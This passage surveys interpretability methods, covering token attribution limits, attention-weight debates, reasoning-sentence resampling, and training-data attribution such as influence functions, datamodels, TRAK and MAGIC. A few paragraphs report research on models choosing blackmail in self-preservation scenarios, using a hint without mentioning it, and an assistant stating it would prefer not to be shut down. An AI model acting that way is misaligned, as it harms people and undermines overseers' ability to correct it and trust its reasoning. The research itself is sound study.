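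- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. (A feature here can be a token, a pixel or a column in a table.)

The theorem treats the user of the scores as someone who has to decide between two hypotheses. Both concern what happens to the output when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its real value. Under the null hypothesis the output follows some function $g^{(0)}$ over that range, say a rising one, and under the alternative it follows $g^{(1)}$, say a falling one. An applicant for a loan who wonders whether a higher income would help or hurt faces a choice like this. The user sees only the scores $\Phi(f)$ and applies some rule $h$ that converts them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two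 numbers measure the quality of the rule:

$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big] \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f))$$

$\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ contains all models that follow $g^{(0)}$ near the input, and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ contains all those that follow $g^{(1)}$. Because of the infimum, specificity and sensitivity are the probabilities of a right answer for the worst-case model of each kind. Both would be 1 for a perfect rule. For any rule that ignores the scores, they add up to 1; tossing a coin, for example, gives 0.5 for both.

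Bilodeau and colleagues first assume that feature $j$ can vary continuously around its real value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range $\pm\delta$. This usually holds, since a typical baseline is an all-black image or the whole training set. They also assume that the class of possible models includes models that follow $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$ within the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, because ReLU networks can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

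Under these assumptions, every rule $h$ based on a complete and linear method satisfies

$$\text{Spec}(h) + \text{Sens}(h) \le 1$$

In the worst case, then, the scores are no better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that differ in the respect the user cares about but have the same score. Consider a model that depends only on feature $j$. By linearity and completeness, its score must be $f(x_j)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. The hypothesis specifies $f$ only near $x_j$, so we can change $f$ further away, where some of the baseline lies, to give the baseline average any value and therefore produce any score $\phi$. We construct one model that follows $g^{(0)}$ and another that follows $g^{(1)}$, both with the same $\phi$. Because the rule receives the same score in both cases, it must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$. It is therefore right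 with probability at most $1 - p$ on one model and $p$ on the other.

Occlusion isn't complete (its scores for AND add up to 2), so the theorem doesn't cover it. But when a model depends on only one feature, occlusion also scores that feature as the output at $x$ minus the output at the baseline, so the same construction works.

#### Do ordinary models behave like the worst case?

The theorem is a worst-case result, so the bent functions in its proof might never arise in real training. Bilodeau and colleagues looked at this in two ways.

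They first considered the simple functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If $n = 2$ and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. They put the rate of wrong signs between 25% and 50% for baselines of this kind.

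They also trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three of them image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks with different seeds and drew 20 test examples. To measure each feature's actual effect, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

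SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On some of the tables, the gradient did much better, as did LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies), two other methods that stay close to the real input. On images, every method performed about as well as chance.

So real networks can behave about as badly as the theorem suggests. However, none of the eight datasets contained text. A token also can't be raised by 10%, and the most natural question about a token is usually what happens without it. Occlusion measures that for one particular way of removing the token.

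#### What the theorem leaves standing

All the methods work for linear models. If $f(x) = w \cdot x$, integrated gradients gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and dividing by the known difference $x_i - x'_i$ recovers $w_i$. The gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, since it measures how the output responds to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can have perfect specificity and sensitivity for such changes, while complete and linear methods still fail because they depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

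The most dependable option is to run the model repeatedly on the inputs of interest. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the input, and we want to know whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random points gives perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs are enough for 92% sensitivity on a single feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features require roughly 20,000.

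All of this concerns behaviour close to one input. Mechanism is harder to determine, because even a model's complete behaviour can fit several procedures, as with the two formulas for AND. Scores that don't determine even the nearby behaviour therefore narrow down the possible mechanisms less than the complete behaviour would.

### Every baseline sets a different comparison

For $f(x) = x(1-x)$ at $x = 1$, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 0, a baseline of 0.5 gives $-0.25$, and a baseline of 2 gives $+2$. The model and input are the same in all three cases, so the change in sign comes entirely from the baseline.

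Images have a conventional baseline, the black image. For language models, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes from an interpretability research group, lists five options: vectors of zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens, the average of all token vectors, and random text. The choice can change the scores dramatically. An ordinary word can also serve as the baseline. In the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing "Dallas" with "Houston" should barely affect the logit of "Austin", since both cities are in Texas, so "Dallas" would get a score near zero. Replacing it with "Oakland" should lower the logit a lot, which would give "Dallas" a high score. Neither score is the true importance of "Dallas", because the first measures the effect of changing the city within Texas and the second measures the effect of changing the state.

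Integrated gradients has another problem with text. The straight line it follows between the vector for a mask token and the vector for "Dallas" passes through points that don't correspond to any token. Bau Lab describes a 2024 variant that follows a curved path closer to the vectors of real words and performs better on some language tasks.

### Prompts with holes in them

Deleting a token removes information and also produces a text that may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may change for either reason.

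Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this matters with a simple case. Someone fine-tunes BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token. This always compares the model's output for the word with its output for a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in the fine-tuning. The data can't have taught the model how to judge that input, so its output there depends mostly on things like the random seed. Every word's importance score then depends on the seed too, which people don't expect such a score to reflect.

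They reject the more common complaint that one can't tell whether the missing information or the unnatural input caused the change. For a given trained model, they say, the cause is clear, because somebody replaced the tokens and the prediction changed. The problem is how people interpret the score. This seems right, and it usefully separates reliance from the broader claims people attach to it. The score accurately describes the result of an experiment, but that experiment may have little to do with how the model handles normal text.

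To test how much it matters how tokens are removed, Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured the models' accuracy. Each method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy had to come from how they were removed.

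The models were most accurate when the researchers blocked attention to the removed tokens or replaced them with mask tokens. On sentiment, BERT was up to 10.5 percentage points less accurate with vectors of zeros than with mask tokens. RoBERTa was up to 4.7 points less accurate when the tokens were cut out and the gap closed than when attention to them was blocked. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model, and averaging over many such fillings, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy may therefore be a poor measure of how natural an input is, since the filled-in texts should look the most natural of all but can contain misleading words. For example, replacing "dull" with "charming" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite sentiment.

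Hase and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a second copy of every training example with most of its tokens removed, so that incomplete texts were no longer unlike the training data. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, accuracy on incomplete ones rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

Training on incomplete texts also changed how much individual tokens mattered. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short documents, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the tokens whose removal would lower the model's confidence the most. Removing them lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in the ordinary models, but only 31.6 in the models trained on incomplete texts. The researchers attribute the gap to ordinary models' erratic reactions to incomplete text. Some of it may also come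 from the training itself, since a model that often sees only a few words probably learns to use whatever evidence is left. In either case, the training produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain a large language model that already exists.

Adding unfamiliar features to an input can cause similar confusion. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, waited until training had finished and then added a misleading feature to test inputs, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image with a certain label. Several attribution methods gave the pixel a high score. Tan and colleagues see this as a sign that the methods rationalise the output. They argue that the model had never learned to use the pixel. But if the model ignored the pixel, occluding it would change nothing and its occlusion score would be zero. A nonzero score is better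 read as evidence that the network does react to the pixel, even though nobody trained it to.

### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

These worries go back to work on images, where attribution methods produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the highest scores. For years researchers judged these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimal test in which researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and check whether the map changes. If the map stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't show what the model learned.

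Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The plain gradient and GradCAM, which works with the last convolutional layer, passed. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of properly trained networks. The results were similar. They noted that the failing methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model.

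Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, although Bau Lab's notes list it among the methods that passed. With random weights in the upper layers, the signs of the scores no longer had anything to do with the original ones. But the map still showed a recognisable bird. The formula explains why: it multiplies the gradients by $x_i - x'_i$, which with a black baseline is the image itself, so the outline of the bird shows through whatever the gradients are. (Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model. Their derivation gives $w/2$ where completeness requires $w$, but the argument doesn't depend on the factor.)

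*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the *Sanity Checks* test depends on the images used. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and compared a model trained to name the digit, one trained to name the shape, and a random network. Even guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, highlighting whichever object determined the label. When an image contains only one object, a good map of a trained model and a meaningless map of a random one may both trace that object. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, and passing it shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way.

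### The dispute over attention weights

Attention looked like a more direct source of explanations to language researchers. It assigns a weight to every position in the text, and the weights add up to 1. Many papers displayed these weights as a heatmap and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation on recurrent networks, the dominant type before transformers. These networks read a text word by word in both directions, then use attention once to combine the results. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

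Attention weights agreed only weakly with both measures. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, their average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and their average correlation with the effect of leaving words out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. In a much simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layers caused the weak agreement. By the time attention is applied, the vector at the position of "waste" may contain information from the whole review, so a high weight there needn't mean that the word "waste" was important.

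They then altered the attention weights of trained models and left everything else unchanged. For one negative film review, shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. An optimiser also found weights that concentrated on "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. For many examples in most datasets, they could find very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records. When a patient had diabetes, a few indicative words determined the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

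Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the evidence from correlations convincing, but not the evidence from altered weights. They argued that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, so weights that an optimiser picks separately for each review don't belong to any actual model. They also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

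They backed this up with four tests. In the first, they fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained. On two datasets of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, hardly changed (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped both datasets because a model that doesn't need attention is little use for testing whether attention explains anything. In the second, they trained eight models with different seeds to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which made the altered weights look less remarkable.

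The third test took attention weights from a trained network and imposed them on a simple model that saw each word in isolation. For the fourth, they trained complete adversary models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. Such models did exist. They matched the original's accuracy on all four remaining datasets, and their attention was very different. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the adversaries' weights on the simple model, it usually did much worse:

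| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that, because the adversaries exist, anyone looking for the one faithful account of a model's decision should be cautious.

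Much of the disagreement was over the word "explanation". Some people want a plausible reason for the prediction, and attention can often provide one. Others want to know what actually led the model to its answer, and both papers are discouraging for them. An adversary is a separate model with its own parameters, so it shows that another mechanism could produce the same predictions, as the Pizza did for the Clock. It doesn't show that attention had no effect on the original model's output. Jain and Wallace's shuffling is more informative on that point, because they changed the attention in the original model itself and found that on many inputs the output hardly depends on where the attention goes.

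*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon. The heatmaps are even harder to interpret for transformers, because every layer mixes information between positions. Bau Lab recommends using raw attention weights to study what a single layer attends to, but advises against using them to measure how important words are for the output.

### From tokens to sentences

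Current language models often work with long documents and write pages of reasoning, which makes single tokens an awkward unit to score. Recent methods score whole sentences instead.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates which sentences in a document led a model to make a particular statement. It deletes random selections of sentences, records how probable the model's original response remains each time, and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does for tokens. Most sentences are irrelevant to any one statement, so it uses a fitting method that sets most coefficients to zero, and as few as 32 runs can then be enough. Deleting sentences also leaves a less strange text than deleting words. But as with AND and OR, the coefficients can't show whether the model needs both of two sentences or just one of them, no matter which. If two sentences state the same fact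 and the model needs only one, a linear fit to all four combinations of the two gives each a coefficient of ½. It gives the same coefficients if the model needs both.

With written reasoning, researchers can replace a sentence instead of deleting it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) stop a model just before a sentence in its reasoning and let it continue from there 100 times. They keep the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare the final answers with those the model reaches when the original sentence stays in place. The model writes all the replacement text itself, so the test doesn't depend on text the model wouldn't produce. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Its reasoning was leading to the wrong answer, 20, until it wrote that it could convert the number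 to decimal first, which led to the correct answer, 19. Sentences like this one, which set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step, generally influenced the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

However, a model may make the same point again a few sentences later, in which case a single replacement will understate how much the point matters. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the point stopped reappearing. They found that important planning statements were hard to remove this way but had large effects once removed. They also found that editing the reasoning by hand, a common practice, had smaller and less stable effects than resampling.

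One of their experiments used scenarios in which a model sometimes resorts to blackmail. Resampling the sentences about self-preservation in its written reasoning had little effect on how often it chose blackmail, even though such sentences appear often and look like the motive. Token or sentence scores are most useful for ruling out a plausible explanation of a model's behavior, as they did here, and less useful for finding the correct one. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a hint that it used without ever mentioning it. The hint shifted many later sentences slightly, and its influence persisted after they removed it from the prompt, so no single sentence would have revealed it. To learn what the network computed while it wrote those sentences, researchers would need to intervene on its internal parts.

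## What do scores for training examples show?

Unlike token attribution, data attribution concerns the training that produced the network. Its simplest form is leave-one-out retraining, which gives the score $\psi_j(x)$ from the first section. This takes too much compute for large models, so most methods estimate the score without retraining.

### The influence function

Statisticians developed the best-known estimate in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affected a fitted line. Koh and Liang (2017) extended it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

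Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$ over the $n$ training examples. Koh and Liang change the weight of one example by a small amount $\epsilon$ and ask where the minimum moves:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)\big]$$

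Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as deleting it. The derivation has four steps:

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. If the parameters have moved by only a small amount $\Delta$, then $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, because $\hat\theta$ was itself a minimum.
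3. Dropping terms that are small even compared with $\epsilon$ leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$, so $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
4. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ and multiplying by the gradient of the output gives the estimated effect of deleting $z$:

$$f_{\theta_{-z}}(x) - f_{\hat\theta}(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

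(The score $\psi$ is the same quantity with the opposite sign, since it subtracts the new output from the old one.) An example gets a large score if the model still fits it badly and the parameter change that would improve the fit would also change the output on $x$. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would hardly affect how well the model fits those examples, removing $z$ can move the parameters a long way in that direction.

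### Fitting one number to four

Suppose the whole model is one number $\theta$, the training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on an example $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The best fit is the average, 4. Deleting the 10 lowers it to 2, an exact effect of $-2$.

The influence function uses the Hessian, which is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the deleted example, which is $4 - 10 = -6$. The estimate is $\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$.

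The estimate falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the loss with all four examples present. Each example contributes a quarter of the curvature, so only $\frac{3}{4}$ remains after the deletion, and dividing $-1.5$ by $\frac{3}{4}$ gives the correct $-2$. With $n$ examples, the formula recovers $(n-1)/n$ of the exact effect. For a thousand examples the error is 0.1%, so this particular flaw matters little in practice.

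The fitted number can also be written as a product, $\theta = uv$, with $u$ and $v$ trained instead of $\theta$. This is about the smallest model with internal structure. Any pair with $uv = 4$ fits the four examples best, for instance 2 and 2, or 8 and 0.5. Without the 10, any pair with $uv = 2$ fits best. Deleting the 10 still changes the prediction by exactly $-2$, but the data don't determine $u$ and $v$ in either case.

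The influence formula now breaks down. At any of the best fits, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & uv \\ uv & u^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is $u^2v^2 - u^2v^2 = 0$. Such a matrix is called singular and has no inverse. The reason is visible in the model: raising $u$ slightly and lowering $v$ to match leaves the product alone, so the loss is flat in that direction. Large networks have a great many flat directions of this sort.

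The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every entry on the diagonal of $H$. It has the same effect as a penalty for moving the parameters away from where they are. In the example, the damped estimate works out as

$$-1.5 \times \frac{u^2 + v^2}{u^2 + v^2 + \lambda}$$

| $u$ | $v$ | Prediction | Exact effect of deleting 10 | Estimate with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
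| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −1.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 | −1.42 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | −2 | −1.48 |

The three models make the same prediction and respond to the deletion in the same way, so exact retraining can't distinguish them. Their damped estimates differ slightly because the penalty restrains some pairs more than others. This difference is hardly useful for discovering what is inside a model, since computing the damped estimate already requires $u$ and $v$.

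### What the estimate matches in a deep network

Koh and Liang first checked the formula on logistic regression, a simple model with a single best fit, and its predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. But in that test they continued training from the existing parameters after each deletion rather than retraining from scratch.

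That choice turned out to matter a great deal. Later researchers compared influence estimates with full retraining, found poor agreement, and described influence functions as fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

- Warm start: the formula describes a small move from the trained parameters, while retraining starts from the initial ones and may end up at a different solution.
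- Proximity: damping holds the parameters near their old values, and retraining does not.
- Non-convergence: engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training changes the model whether or not anyone deletes an example.
- Linearisation: the formula treats a curved response as a straight line. (This is the gap between $-1.5$ and $-2$ above.)
- Solver error: nobody can invert the Hessian of a large network exactly.

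In their experiments with neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement. They are also not errors in the ordinary sense, because they arise from comparing the formula with an experiment it doesn't describe. Bae and colleagues constructed an experiment that it does describe, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the parameters $\theta^s$ where training stopped, they look for the parameters that minimise

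$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D_i$ measures how far the new prediction on example $i$ is from the old one. The first term therefore keeps predictions as they were, the second pushes the model to do worse on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$.

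They trained five image networks on handwritten digits and deleted one randomly chosen example at a time. The rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. The correlation with the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99. They made only 20 deletions per network, and removing a random digit probably changes very little, so noise may explain some of the low correlation with retraining. Still, the contrast is large, and it has held up well enough that recent work such as *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the PBRF as the quantity that influence functions compute.

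Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the existing model would change if someone pushed it to get a training example wrong while otherwise disturbing it as little as possible. People had wanted to know what the model would have become if it had been retrained without the example. The difference hardly matters for finding mislabelled examples, but it matters more for explanation. An example could have been essential in forming some mechanism early in training and still have almost no effect as measured by the PBRF, because the finished model no longer depends on it.

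### Predicting retraining by retraining

A more direct approach is to train many models on different subsets of the data and compare their outputs. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For a given test image, they recorded how strongly each model's output favored the correct label. They then fitted a linear model to predict this number from which training images were included. Each training image's coefficient in the linear model is its score for that test image.

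These linear models predicted the average outcome of training on new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. They also worked for deliberate deletions. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the training set) made models misclassify the image.

Random halves also help reveal the contributions of redundant documents. If two training documents state the same fact and the model needs only one of them, deleting either one alone changes nothing, just as deleting "great" changed nothing when "superb" was still there. A random half often leaves out one of the two, so the other one's contribution shows up. The coefficients still can't show whether either document is enough or both are needed, for the same reason as with sentences in a prompt.

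Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes a class of models rather than any particular one. It predicts what a training procedure produces on average, so two networks trained on the same data with different seeds have the same datamodel even if they work differently.

#### Cheaper predictions

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) looked for similar accuracy without thousands of training runs. Their method treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. It represents each example by its gradient, compressed with random projections. It then applies a formula for deleting examples from a logistic regression and averages the results over a handful of trained models. They report that TRAK could match datamodels on two standard tasks while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

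Researchers compare methods for scoring training examples using the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, predict each retrained model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A perfect method would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.

By this measure TRAK is useful but far from accurate. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.32 for a classifier of cats and dogs and about 0.17 for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, trained on Wikipedia text. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that treating the network as linear introduces a substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones, whereas using too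 few random projections can destroy even that distinction. The analysis covers models with fewer parameters than training examples and does not fully cover the opposite case.

#### Predicting one particular model

Part of the difficulty is that training is random. If $f$ is the output after training on some dataset and $\hat f$ is a prediction that uses only the dataset, the expected squared error splits in two:

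$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term. It can't touch the second, which comes from differences between runs on identical data.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the second term by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the examples and every other random choice. They then ask how this particular training run would have ended if the data had been different. To answer this, they differentiate through the run, working backwards from the final output through every training step to the weight of each example. This gives the exact derivative without needing the Hessian.

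When a random 1% of the training data was removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a small Google language model that was fine-tuned on instructions for the experiment, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the method still relies on a linear approximation around the original training run.

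Explaining many outputs with MAGIC takes a lot of compute, since each output requires three to five times as much as training the model. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in an example's weight have predictable effects, so researchers have to adjust many standard training procedures before using it.

| Method | What researchers compared it with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
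| Influence functions (Bae and colleagues) | Retraining from scratch without one example | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Influence functions (Bae and colleagues) | The PBRF | 0.52 to 0.99 |
| Datamodels | Average output of models trained on new random halves | above 0.99 |
| TRAK (Zhang, Deng and colleagues) | Retraining on random subsets | 0.32 (images), about 0.17 (text) |
| MAGIC | The same run, repeated without a random 1% of the data | 0.96 (images), 0.97 (text) |

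These numbers come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking. Deleting one example produces a much weaker signal than deleting half the data, and averaging over many models removes noise that is present in a single run.

Ilyas and Engstrom have nearly solved the problem of predicting small deletions, at least for networks of this size. But even a perfect solution might show little about mechanism. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the damped influence function gave different estimates for different pairs, while the better method, differentiating through a completed training run, gives $-1.5$ for every pair because the derivative of the fitted average is the same whatever the starting values.

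### Scores from models that have learned nothing

Zhang, Deng and colleagues computed TRAK scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning it on the Wikipedia text, then tested how well these scores predicted the results of fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.182, slightly higher than the 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. Even scores from networks with random parameters predicted the results of retraining clearly better than chance, both for simple classifiers and for an image network.

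Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that an untrained network's gradients already point in directions that would reduce the loss, which is enough to identify useful examples. This helps anyone who wants to select data with little compute. But a network with random parameters has not yet learned a mechanism for the task, so if scores computed from it predict the effects of training data, that success can't be evidence that the scores describe a learned mechanism. Adebayo and colleagues counted it as a failure when a saliency map stayed much the same after they randomised the network's weights, since the map was meant to explain the trained network. Data scores can predict the effects of training and still fail that test as explanations.

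The scores carry some information about the architecture. Zhang, Deng and colleagues predicted the cat and dog classifier using scores from substitute networks trained on the same data. A network of the same type with 1.5% of the parameters reached 0.21, while logistic regression reached 0.05. Training a substitute to imitate the classifier's outputs more closely made little difference. Two models can therefore give similar answers but differ in which training examples affect them most. This suggests that data scores depend on how a network learns as well as on what it outputs.

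### Matching text word for word

All the methods so far estimate the result of an intervention on the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a simpler method built at the Allen Institute for AI, takes a response from one of the institute's open language models and searches the model's complete training data, trillions of tokens, for the longest passages that match the response word for word. It then displays the documents that contain them.

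The tool doesn't retrain the model, so a match doesn't predict how the model would behave if it were retrained without the matching document. Even if a phrase appears in thousands of documents, the model may not have needed any of them, and it may have put a common phrase together by itself. Liu and colleagues caution users against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The tool is useful for checking whether a striking sentence is original and for finding where a claim might have come from.

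Verbatim matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the names of variables and functions had changed. It did well on very short snippets, since these rarely contain a changed name. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the changed names broke the text into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

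*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a language model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. The paper takes this as a sign that the model doesn't simply reproduce moral verdicts from its training data. That may well be true, but these matches are weak evidence for it. A verdict is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would contain few of the copied tokens in any case, and a model can learn a verdict from a document without repeating its wording.

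### Reading a method off the influential examples

Researchers often look at the content of the influential examples as well as their scores. If a model's arithmetic depends on documents that explain arithmetic, it is natural to think that the model learned to calculate.

In an early example, Koh and Liang used scores for training images to compare two classifiers that distinguished dogs from fish. They measured how each training image influenced the classification of one fish photograph that both models got right. The first model was a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel. Fish that looked similar to the test image helped it and similar dogs hurt, while images with very different pixels had almost no influence. The second was Inception, a deep network with only its last layer trained on the task. Its most helpful images shared the distinctive features of clownfish,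 and some were photographs of dogs that looked nothing like the test image. Koh and Liang concluded that the two models reached the same answer in very different ways.

The scores support this conclusion, but the researchers already knew how a support vector machine works, and the pattern they found follows from its formula. They understood Inception much less well, and the influential images suggested what it was sensitive to but did not establish how it computed its predictions.

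#### Imitation or planning

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a damped approximation of the Hessian to estimate the PBRF. In one example, an AI assistant says it would prefer not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts mostly shared phrases with this reply, whereas for the largest model they shared its themes, such as survival and AI systems with human-like emotions. Grosse and colleagues saw the same shift from wording to meaning in other cases, and concluded that such role-play looked more like imitation of similar behaviour in the training data than sophisticated planning.

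The influential texts are consistent with imitation, but they would probably be consistent with planning too. A model that had learned to represent a character's goals and work out what the character would do might well have learned this from stories about characters with goals. To tell imitation from planning, we would need a case where the two would lead to different influential texts, and it isn't obvious what that case would be.

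Their best evidence about how models store information came from changing the order of a training text while keeping its meaning the same. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", a text had a strong influence if it mentioned the first president before the name. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. This counts against the idea that the model stores the fact in a form it can use in both directions.

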